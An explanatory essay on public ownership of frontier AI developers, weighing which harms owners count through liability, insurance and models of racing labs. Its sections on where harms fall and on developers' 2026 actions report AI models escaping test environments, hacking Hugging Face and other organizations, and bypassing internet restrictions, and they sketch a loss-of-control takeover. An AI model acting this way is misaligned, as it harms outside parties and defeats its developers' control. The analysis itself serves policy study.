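# Which harms a national owner counts when it develops frontier AI

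## Owners, harms and the current proposals for public ownership

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do much of this work. They decide how quickly to train a new system, how long to test it and whether to release it, and a mistake could hurt many people who have no say in those decisions. During 2026 a senator, several economists and columnists, and some of the industry's executives suggested that the public should own part or all of these firms. Some wanted to spread the profits, while others thought a state would handle a dangerous technology more carefully than shareholders do.

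The effect of public ownership depends on which harms the state takes into account. A government answers, at best, to its own citizens, but the worst accidents with frontier AI would also harm people in other countries.

### What it means to count a harm

Suppose a factory stands on a river, upstream of a town. Releasing its waste untreated saves the factory's owner $3 million a year. The waste costs the town $4 million a year in illness and water treatment, and costs a fishing port further downstream, in another country, $6 million a year in lost catch. These losses are externalities, which are costs that fall on people other than the one who decides. (An externality can also be a benefit, as when farmers use the factory's road for free.) The owner lives far away and bears none of the $10 million, so the owner releases the waste.

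An owner internalizes a harm when it bears the harm, or gives it weight, so that the harm changes its decision. This might happen because a court orders the factory's owner to pay the town's bills, or because the owner has a conscience. The town might also buy the factory, and then the people who drink the water would decide whether to install a filter. Going without one would save them $3 million but lose them $4 million, so they would install it.

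The purchase also saves the port, but only by luck. If the waste had cost the town $2 million a year, the townspeople would have gone on dumping to keep their $3 million, and the port would still have lost its $6 million.

An owner's harm share is the fraction of the total harm that the owner counts. The absentee owner's harm share is zero. The town's is 4/10 in the first version of the story and 2/8 in the second. The benefit share is the fraction of the total gain that an owner counts, and here it equals 1 for either owner, since whoever holds the factory pockets the whole saving. An owner goes ahead when

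benefit share × total gain > harm share × total harm.

Someone who cared equally about everybody on the river would set both shares to 1 and would never dump. For frontier AI, the totals cover the whole world and the harm is possible rather than certain, so the same comparison gives an acceptable risk, the highest probability of catastrophe at which an owner still prefers to go ahead.

The harm share measures the harm an owner counts, which may be less than the harm its people suffer. For example, a town council paid by the factory's managers could ignore illness among its own voters.

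### Where the harms of frontier AI fall

Some losses fall on the owner, which needs no persuading to count them. A developer that has to withdraw a new model after a security failure loses the revenue that was meant to cover the cost of training it. Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that frontier models lose their value within months, when newer ones appear. Even a short withdrawal could therefore eliminate most of what a model would have earned.

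Other losses fall on the owner's fellow citizens. If criminals used an American model to shut down part of the American power grid, most of the people who lost power would hold no stake in the developer. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett worry about attacks on targets such as power grids and water systems. In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) summarises their case for nationalization and then disputes it.

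The same model can cause harm abroad. If a gang uses it to impersonate bank staff and empty savings accounts in Indonesia, the victims cannot vote in American elections and would struggle to sue in an American court.

Finally, some harms fall on everyone, such as loss of control, a catastrophe in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop them. During testing, for example, a system could copy itself to computers in dozens of countries and from there take over the networks that banks, food supplies and armies depend on. This would harm the owner and several billion other people, whose losses might never have been considered by whoever decided to run the test.

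Much smaller failures of control have already happened. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists several from 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It later acknowledged that they had also accessed four other services. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. A Meta model hacked another company after a testing error gave it internet access. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they were all externalities because the break-ins happened to outside organizations.

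### Degrees of state ownership

A share in a company usually carries a claim on its profits and a vote on how to run it. A government can acquire either without the other, but the vote matters far more for safety. From here on, "national owner" means a single state that owns or fully controls a frontier AI developer and decides how fast and how safely it works. Much of what newspapers call nationalization does not meet this definition.

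| Form of ownership | What the state receives | Who decides about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | A small share of profits | The company, unless the stake includes a veto |
| Controlling stake | Half of the profits or more | The state, through votes and board seats |
| State agency | Any surplus, and direct use of the systems | Officials, under the legislature's oversight |
| Secret military project | Capabilities, with profit beside the point | The executive and the armed forces, with little outside scrutiny |

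Minority government stakes in companies are now common in the United States. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The best-known holding is roughly 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends an even weaker form of ownership for AI: shares without votes, or warrants (rights to buy shares later on agreed terms), held in a fund separate from the ministries that regulate AI. Kalash wants that separation because a state that profits from a company may grow reluctant to investigate it or hold it liable. A passive stake could therefore leave the public worse protected, because it gives the government a reason to want the company's value to rise but no vote on whether the next model is safe to train.

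The federal government holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto certain corporate decisions regardless of how much stock it owns. Adam Thierer reports in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that the Trump administration has used this right to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. With a similar right over an AI developer, the government could stop the release of a dangerous model, but the veto would not by itself let it make the company do better safety research.

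State agencies and secret projects both leave the whole decision to the state, but different people within it decide. When an agency publishes its budget and testifies to a legislature, its critics can learn what it is doing. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had almost no critics who could do so. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in an essay that by 2026 or 2027 the US government would be asking whether it needed a similar project for AI.

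### Who proposed what in 2026

The smallest of the proposals came from OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, floated the idea that leading AI developers should each give 5 percent of their equity to an American public fund, according to a Financial Times report relayed in July by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to a CNBC figure quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). CNBC explained that the company hoped to defuse political pressure in Washington, where President Trump had begun to talk of a "partnership" between AI firms and the public. Even if the shares carried votes, 5 percent would not be enough to stop a training run. In March, Altman entertained a much larger government role, musing that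 it might be better if building artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work), were a government project, as Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* records.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders argues that humanity should share the wealth from AI because companies built their systems from its books, songs and conversations. He also argues that the public needs some control over AI because, as it grows smarter than people, it might "function independently, with potentially catastrophic consequences". His bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, followed on June 18. It would require a company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI to pay a one-time tax in newly issued stock, leaving the Treasury with 50 percent of every class of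 share. A company with 100 shares, for example, would issue another 100 to the Treasury. The tax would apply to chipmakers and data centres as well as model developers. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion and the first dividend at more than $1,000 a person.

The bill would transfer real power to the state. The president would appoint a commission of seven from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the commission would vote the shares and choose directors. Those directors could put public safety ahead of profit without fear of a shareholder lawsuit. With exactly half the votes, they could defeat any motion that needs a majority but could not pass one alone.

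One clause weakens the commission's power to slow AI development. It bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete, and an agreement that they will all train more slowly looks very much like such coordination. Read strictly, the clause would let the commission slow developers one at a time but not together, although Sanders says the public must be able to "slow it down".

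In their essay, Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator) go further than the bill on ownership and worry less about catastrophe. They propose that if investors conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic will never make enough money, the United States should take over the failing companies and turn them into public agencies. Research would go to something like the national laboratories, which Congress funds and oversees, and the data centres would become utilities, like water or electricity. Schneier and Sanders expect this to bring open models, properly licensed training data and freedom from advertisers. They call the replacement of humans by AGI a "fanciful" goal. One of their reasons for public ownership bears on risk, since a single public owner could end the competing training runs of rival firms and decide how much training is worth its cost to the public.

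Baig and Annett centred their case for state control, published in Singapore's Business Times in May, on danger. They argued that states control nuclear technology because it can light a city or destroy one, and that AI has the same double use and perhaps deserves the same treatment. In the podcast notes to DBS's *AI and National Interest with Dr. Anthony Annett*, Baig adds strategic importance and fairness to public safety as reasons, and allows for a large public shareholding instead of full nationalization. The journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction outright, and argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that nobody should leave such a weapon with oligarchs. Three days later, after readers took him to favour a rescue of the owners, he published *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He also objects that the industry is embedding itself in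 the security state, although nationalization would put the weapon directly into that state's hands.

### The objections

Thierer distinguishes "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, from "soft" nationalization through equity stakes and profit-sharing, and rejects both in favour of general taxes and regulation. He argues that officials would pick winners, companies would compete for political favour, and the United States would lose ground to foreign rivals. He is most alarmed about speech, because a government with a stake in the companies through which people get their information could press them to change what their models say. He hardly discusses catastrophe in his R Street Institute essay. But the Illinois plant is good evidence for his claim that governments use such powers for political ends, and a power meant for safety could be used in the same way.

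Khanna, writing in Singapore's Straits Times, argues against the nuclear analogy because inspectors can count uranium and guards can fence a reactor, whereas AI is code and know-how that has already spread across borders and onto millions of laptops. He concedes that nationalization might bring safer AI, but he argues that state laboratories would be slower and their AI very likely less capable. The force of this objection depends on the developer's rivals. If none is close behind, a slower and safer developer is what advocates of public ownership want, but if a less careful rival is about to overtake it, the delay may do little for anyone's safety.

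He also concedes more than his conclusion suggests. He thinks the nuclear analogy "holds some water" for the few most capable systems, and he wants the state to control those. He objects to the state owning the rest of the industry. He also mentions in passing that treaties between states bind the national owners of nuclear technology. A purely national takeover of AI would lack such treaties.

### Since October 2026

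The holdings that CBS News describes include no frontier developer, and the administration's attention has moved to chips. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that in late November Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. The market failure that Schneier and Sanders set as their condition does not seem to have happened either. Day (2026) states in *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its first public share sale on November 18. That is an opinion piece by an opponent of the company and less reliable than a filing, but if the figure is roughly right, investors are still willing to fund the company.

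The November elections gave Democrats control of Congress, but this may not help the stock levy much. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so Sanders would have to introduce his again, and Trump could still veto it. A Cato analyst told CBS News that he expects the new majority to investigate the equity stakes the government already has. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that in September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also proposed banning superintelligence permanently and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Sanders cited loss of control as the reason, and such a ban would bind a developer whoever owned it.

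### Whose losses?

Advocates of public ownership tend to describe the danger of AI as one to humanity, but the owner they propose is the nation. In the findings of his June bill, Sanders writes that the wealth from AI "must benefit humanity", but the bill would pay the dividends to the American people. Seats on the commission would go to people with experience in pensions, AI or privacy and to representatives of labour and of public safety or national security. The commission must promote "public safety", but the U.S. Senate text does not specify whose. No commissioner would have the job of representing people in other countries.

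Khanna comes close to this problem when he discusses his own country, Singapore. He writes that it does not build frontier models and that its interest lies in good governance of AI that others mostly own and build. For Singapore, an American takeover of OpenAI would replace one foreign owner with another. The new owner would have reason to care about a blackout in Ohio that a private company might have discounted, but it is unclear whose losses it would count if a decision made in Washington put both Ohio and Singapore at risk.

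## What a private developer counts

A private developer's owners might discount a blackout in Ohio because the law limits what it can cost them. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose their investment, but the company's creditors and victims cannot take their homes or savings. If the company runs out of assets, any victims it has not yet paid get nothing.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call people or companies "judgment-proof" when they cannot pay the damages a court awards against them. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this changes their behaviour. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that costs others $100,000 the same as one that costs others $30,000, because either would take everything they have. For the same reason, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

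The gap could be far wider in frontier AI. OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 was $852 billion. If its systems caused a catastrophe that did $20 trillion of damage, and the company went bankrupt, its owners would lose at most 4.3 percent of that amount. They would lose less if the victims failed to prove in court that OpenAI was responsible. The victims would also collect much less than $852 billion, since most of that value reflects expected future profits, which would vanish with the company.

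Under liability, an owner's harm share therefore shrinks as the disaster grows. The company could in principle pay in full for $200 billion of damage, so its harm share is 100 percent. At $20 trillion the share is at most 4.3 percent, and at $200 trillion it is 0.4 percent. The owners have a strong reason to prevent an accident that would ruin them, but no further financial reason to care how many other people it harms.

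Suppose another round of safety testing costs $1 billion and lowers the probability of the $20 trillion catastrophe from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. On average this saves the world $20 billion, far more than the testing costs. The owners would lose $852 billion in the catastrophe, so the testing saves them an average of $852 million. That is less than it costs, so they skip it.

They might decide differently under another legal rule. The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. If a court would regard the extra testing as due care, a company that does the testing escapes liability. It then avoids the full 0.3 percent chance of losing $852 billion, an expected loss of about $2.6 billion, which is more than the testing costs. Shavell showed that a negligence rule can make an injurer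 take proper care even when it has too few assets to pay for the harm. But a court would need to know which tests a careful developer runs, which is hard while developers are still discovering how their systems fail. A company that met the standard would also count none of the remaining harm, so it might train systems that nobody should train.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of environmental accidents as strong evidence that companies do behave this way when they cannot pay for the damage. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive a liability of $20 billion, about the most that any company can insure commercially. Smaller start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to find new investors. That last judgment is already out of date, since Trout valued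 Anthropic at about $60 billion, less than the company reportedly raised in its share sale this November. The largest developers can now pay for a $20 billion disaster, but a $20 trillion one would still bankrupt any of them.

### What insurance covers

Insurance could make a company count harm too large for it to pay for. An insurer that covers a catastrophe charges a premium that reflects how likely the catastrophe is. If the insurer can see how careful the company is, it can charge less for better precautions, so the company saves money by being safer. But a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy the policy. Shavell calculated that someone with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend seven-tenths of the premium on damages that they would otherwise never have paid. This is one reason to make such insurance compulsory, a remedy that Shavell (2005) compared with requiring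 a minimum level of assets.

Ordinary business policies probably cover many of the small harms that AI has done so far, such as losses from a chatbot's false statements, but insurers have begun to exclude some of them. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard clause to general liability policies that excludes injury and damage from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. By the middle of the year they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. By contrast, many insurers that specialise in cyberattacks now promise to pay when AI causes a security failure, though the amount can be small. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million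 policy that might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they probably wouldn't cover the blackout in Ohio. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of another AI insurer told the newspaper that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned investors before its share sale that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, in a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

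Insurers can handle many separate accidents, but they struggle when one error causes many losses at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon estimated that the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 10,000 claims arising from one AI provider's mistake, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The entire surplus of American property and casualty insurers, about $1.1 trillion, would cover 5.5 percent of a $20 trillion loss.

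Some people in the industry want the US government to pay whatever damages developers and their insurers cannot. That would help victims, but a free guarantee would give developers no reason to take more care, and taxpayers would bear a risk they don't control. Trout prefers compulsory insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a mutual insurer that the major developers own together. For disasters too large for any insurer, Trout would have the government charge developers a premium that rises with the risk, in effect a tax on risk. The government would have to collect this premium in advance, because there might be no insurers or courts left to handle claims after a loss of control.

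### How competition raises the price of waiting

Liability concerns people outside the industry. A catastrophe could also destroy the developer's rivals, and competition gives each developer a reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines these two effects in a model of three competing labs.

The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable. A larger share shortens the period but leaves safety researchers less time to learn before each more dangerous system arrives. The model represents the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up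 to a probability of about 11 percent over a year.

A lab gives something up when it slows down by a month, so it will slow down only if the delay removes enough hazard. Gan calls this minimum reduction in hazard the lab's hurdle. It can be built up in three steps.

1. Suppose a common rule slows all three labs together. Nobody gains or loses a place in the race. The labs only wait longer for their money, which Gan prices at 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year. They accept a month's delay if it removes at least 0.25 percent of hazard.

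2. Now suppose each lab decides for itself, but a lottery determines which one ends up leading the market. Waiting still costs a lab 0.25 percent. A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out all three, however, so a lab that slows down protects three businesses and counts only its own. With N labs, each counts one Nth of the hazard that its speed adds. Its hurdle is three times as high, at 0.75 percent.

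3. Finally, let the lab that finishes earlier have a better chance of winning the market. Gan assumes that this prize makes up half of what the labs have at stake, and that a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A month's lead is then worth 2.5 percent of the lab's stake. Adding the 0.25 percent for waiting and multiplying by three gives a hurdle of about 8.3 percent.

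In symbols, the racing hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ measures how strongly a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the total stake. The first term contains the cost of waiting and the hazard that each lab passes on to the others. The second comes entirely from the contest, and it accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 percent.

| How the labs decide | Hurdle for one more month (percent) | Length of takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe (percent) |
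|---|---|---|---|
| Each for itself, with a prize for speed | 8.3 | 18 | 75 |
| Each for itself, with no prize for speed | 0.75 | 55 | 12 |
| Under a common rule | 0.25 | 69 | 6 |

These figures are inputs and outputs of a scenario, and Gan states that they are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research, and chooses κ to produce that result. The 8.3 percent is therefore the hurdle labs would need to race that hard, and nobody has measured it in a real company. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the racing hurdle drops to 1.7 percent and a common rule reduces the probability to about 4 percent. The ranking of the three cases stays the same, but it depends on delay being useful. If safety researchers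 learned nothing during the extra months, slowing down would only prolong the exposure to danger.

The common rule maximises the labs' combined payoff, and Gan leaves out losses to anyone else. Three companies with OpenAI's March valuation would have about $2.6 trillion at stake, so even together they would count only 13 percent of a $20 trillion loss. In the model, the whole fall from 75 to 6 percent happens without anyone counting harm to outsiders. A private monopolist that bought every lab would have the same reason to slow down as Gan's coordinated labs. A government that bought them all might therefore be safer mainly because it had ended the contest, and only while no foreign lab kept it going.

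If only one lab adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls much less than it would under the rule, to 57 percent.

### Racing at a loss

A lab may keep racing even when it expects the race to leave it worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but they still pursue it.

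Dziuda explains the reason in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so the firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". For example, a firm in a crowded field might face a 30 percent probability of catastrophe if it stays and 28 percent if it leaves. Its owners would lose 100 in a catastrophe either way, but staying also gives them a chance of the prize, and that chance is worth 14 on average. They expect to lose 16 by staying and 28 by leaving, so they stay, although they would much prefer that nobody had started.

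This may also explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions of dollars to build it. They may sincerely fear the outcome and still find that quitting alone would barely reduce the risk. Bueno de Mesquita points out in the same account that their requests for regulation need not be public-spirited, because a rule that binds every firm lets each one spend more on safety without falling behind. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) reaches a similar diagnosis with a different model. Tan argues that the race will stop only when developers bear the cost of ruin themselves, and calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again. Courts could not enforce that liability for the largest disasters, because the damages would exceed the companies' assets and the insurance they could buy.

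Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the entry of a cautious public project can improve matters "in some environments", because it gives society a safer route to AGI and can lead private competitors to behave more carefully. The model assumes this caution and does not explain why a government would create a project "designed to prioritize safety rather than speed", as UChicago Harris describes it. A public project that hurried would be one more competitor, and in the same model additional competitors make the race more dangerous. Giving each firm more resources would not reliably help either, since it reduces the risk when there are few firms but increases it when there are many.

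### Why a selfish firm might still stop

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that companies which care only about profit do not always race, though the models above might suggest they do. They study two firms that can change their speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises steadily as alignment research and public institutions improve. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits; otherwise there is no danger. The firms give no weight to anyone else's losses.

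When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. The leader stops at some point and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up, because pushing further would add a little profit now but endanger all of its later profit. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can sustain itself, so the firms may race only because each expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh add that firms would find it easier to hold back if they counted any of the harm to society.

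Gan's labs choose one speed for the whole takeoff period, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond. A firm that starts racing can expect its rival to race too, and that prospect can deter both from starting. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until release, restraint became harder to sustain, because a firm could build up a lead in secret before its rival responded. Frontier developers do use systems internally before the public sees them, so this is a serious weakness in the optimistic case.

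Firms may also hold back to learn from someone else's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can make companies release AI too early, but can also make them wait while a rival tries it first. This caution is limited because it depends on another company taking the risk.

Another objection is that founders and employees of AI companies would themselves die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, and limited liability would not protect them. Their lives are a tiny fraction of the world's loss, so by the strict definition their harm share is close to zero. But their share of the world's gain is also close to zero, and their personal stakes could still make them careful. A founder who is already rich would gain little from another billion dollars but could lose several decades of life.

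This motive is strongest for loss of control and weakest for disasters far from the company's offices. It would do little to protect the customers of an Indonesian bank, or people in a country where someone used a model to start an epidemic. It also doesn't solve the problem Dziuda describes, because founders who quit would still be exposed to whatever their competitors built. Some may conclude that they are safer if they win, because they trust themselves more than their rivals.

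Company charters can make directors consider more than the share price. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes. This duty does not specify how much weight each should get. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) contrasts such declarations with the companies' incentive to beat competitors and gain market share, and quotes OpenAI's charter, which expresses concern about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

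### What developers did in 2026

Developers' actions over the past year are better evidence than their charters, because those actions meant giving up time and money. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved a new model planned for release in October because the model had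 not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions suggest that private developers count more than next month's revenue, but they are weaker evidence of whose losses the developers had in mind. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, new regulation and trouble with investors, so a company that cared only about itself might also have paused. The developers also paused after incidents had occurred, whereas to prevent an irreversible catastrophe they would have to pause before it happened.

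In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier" by slowing the development of new capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies from competition. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that the only part of the plan Anthropic committed to on its own was placing outside evaluators inside the company. The slower pace was to come from coordination with others.

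Anthropic had already shown how much this condition matters. In February it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This exception applies when several labs are close together and each fears losing its place, which is when Gan finds the contest most important. The exception did not prevent the summer's pauses, but those lasted weeks, whereas the common rule in Gan's scenario adds more than four years.

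The industry's main joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. Gan argues that it will therefore not slow the race, since each lab would still gain as much as before from getting ahead.

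Audits could still make development safer by leading companies to do more safety work, although in Gan's model racing labs offset part of the benefit by doing more capability research. If every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, using computing power that had served customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, or to 4 percent if the labs also followed a common rule on speed. The model cannot show how well the audits will work, and outsiders may find this hard to judge because the accord does not require the companies to publish the results.

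## What a state would count if it served its citizens

Suppose a government takes over a frontier developer, serves its own citizens faithfully and gives no weight to anyone else. Supporters of national ownership can argue that it will accept less risk than the developer's shareholders did, because it has more to lose. On their argument, a catastrophe would kill or impoverish many of the country's people, and the government counts what all its citizens could lose, whereas the shareholders counted only what they could lose themselves.

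The government's stake is far larger. But a government that counts its citizens' losses will also count their gains, so its larger stake does not by itself imply that it will be cautious.

### A larger stake in the country

The economist Mancur Olson read about an Italian villager who preferred monarchy because a king owns his country. Like the owner of a house, the villager said, "when the wiring is wrong, he fixes it". Olson accepted part of this argument in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He wrote that a ruler has an "encompassing interest" in the country. The larger his share of its income, the more reason he has to pay for public goods such as peace and order, which benefit everyone there.

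An autocrat who collects a third of any rise in national income as tax will spend on roads and police until an extra dollar adds only three dollars to national income, because he gets one of those three back. A project that returned two dollars for every dollar spent would make the country richer, but he would lose money on it. He therefore spends too little on such projects, though much more than a bandit who robs the country and moves on.

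In *An Appreciation of the Tests and Criticisms*, Olson (1986) applied the same reasoning to organizations. A lobby whose members earn 1 percent of the national income pays the full cost of anything it does for the country and receives about 1 percent of the benefit. It will help only if each dollar it spends brings the country at least $100. If its members earned half of the national income, a return of $2 would be enough.

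Voters have a larger stake in the country's economy than an autocrat who collects the same taxes, because they also earn wages and profits. McGuire and Olson (1996) prove in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that a majority with a large enough share of a country's income will stop redistributing money to itself and provide an ideal level of public goods. They call such a majority "super-encompassing". This helps the case for national ownership, because even selfish voters could have reason to protect everyone inside their borders. They have no such reason to protect people abroad, who contribute little to their income.

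Preventing an AI catastrophe is a public good in Olson's sense, because it protects people whether or not they paid for it. In the earlier example, OpenAI's owners skipped $1 billion of testing that would have made a $20 trillion catastrophe 0.1 percentage points less likely, because that reduction was worth only $852 million to them. If a quarter of the damage fell on Americans, a government that served them would count $5 trillion of it. The testing would then save Americans $5 billion on average, so the government would pay for it.

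### What Americans would pay to stay alive

That example treats a catastrophe as a financial loss, but the worst catastrophes would kill people. American agencies put a money value on deaths by looking at what people will pay, or give up in wages, for a slightly lower risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average.

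*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies this figure of $10 million to AI. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. For 340 million Americans, that is $34 trillion. A 1 percent chance of losing the whole company would cost OpenAI's owners an expected $8.5 billion at its March 2026 valuation. For the same risk, a government that served its citizens would count about 4,000 times as much as the owners.

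Jones then calculates how much a society should spend on prevention if it cares only about people already alive. In the model, a typical person divides each year's income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. Without any spending, the risk is 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of it, and an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Even though spending reduces the risk so little, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

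Since nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different ones. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and gives the minimum that the modelling suggests as 1 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

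Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, extends Jones's model to national governments that act for their citizens. She questions whether they would value lives as highly as in that model when the benefits of prevention spill over to other countries, and compares AI with asteroids. When NASA learns to deflect an asteroid, American taxpayers pay and everyone on Earth is safer. She roughly estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion to cut the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by 0.0012 percentage points, or about $0.75 million per American life saved. That is a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model.

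Jones's result depends heavily on this difference. In the baseline case, the first dollar of prevention buys roughly three dollars' worth of safety. If lives are worth a tenth as much, it buys 30 cents' worth, and the best level of spending falls to zero. However, the asteroid budget may be a poor guide to what Americans want. Chevalier cites a survey in which 60 percent of Americans said asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, so the low spending may reflect weak pressure on politicians.

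### Prevention that pays for itself at home

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of a specific list of measures. They want to show that a government can justify far more prevention with the cost-benefit analysis American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution, without appealing to the distant future.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a risk of at least 17 percent over the next century, or about 1.85 percent over the next decade. This gives an American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe this decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

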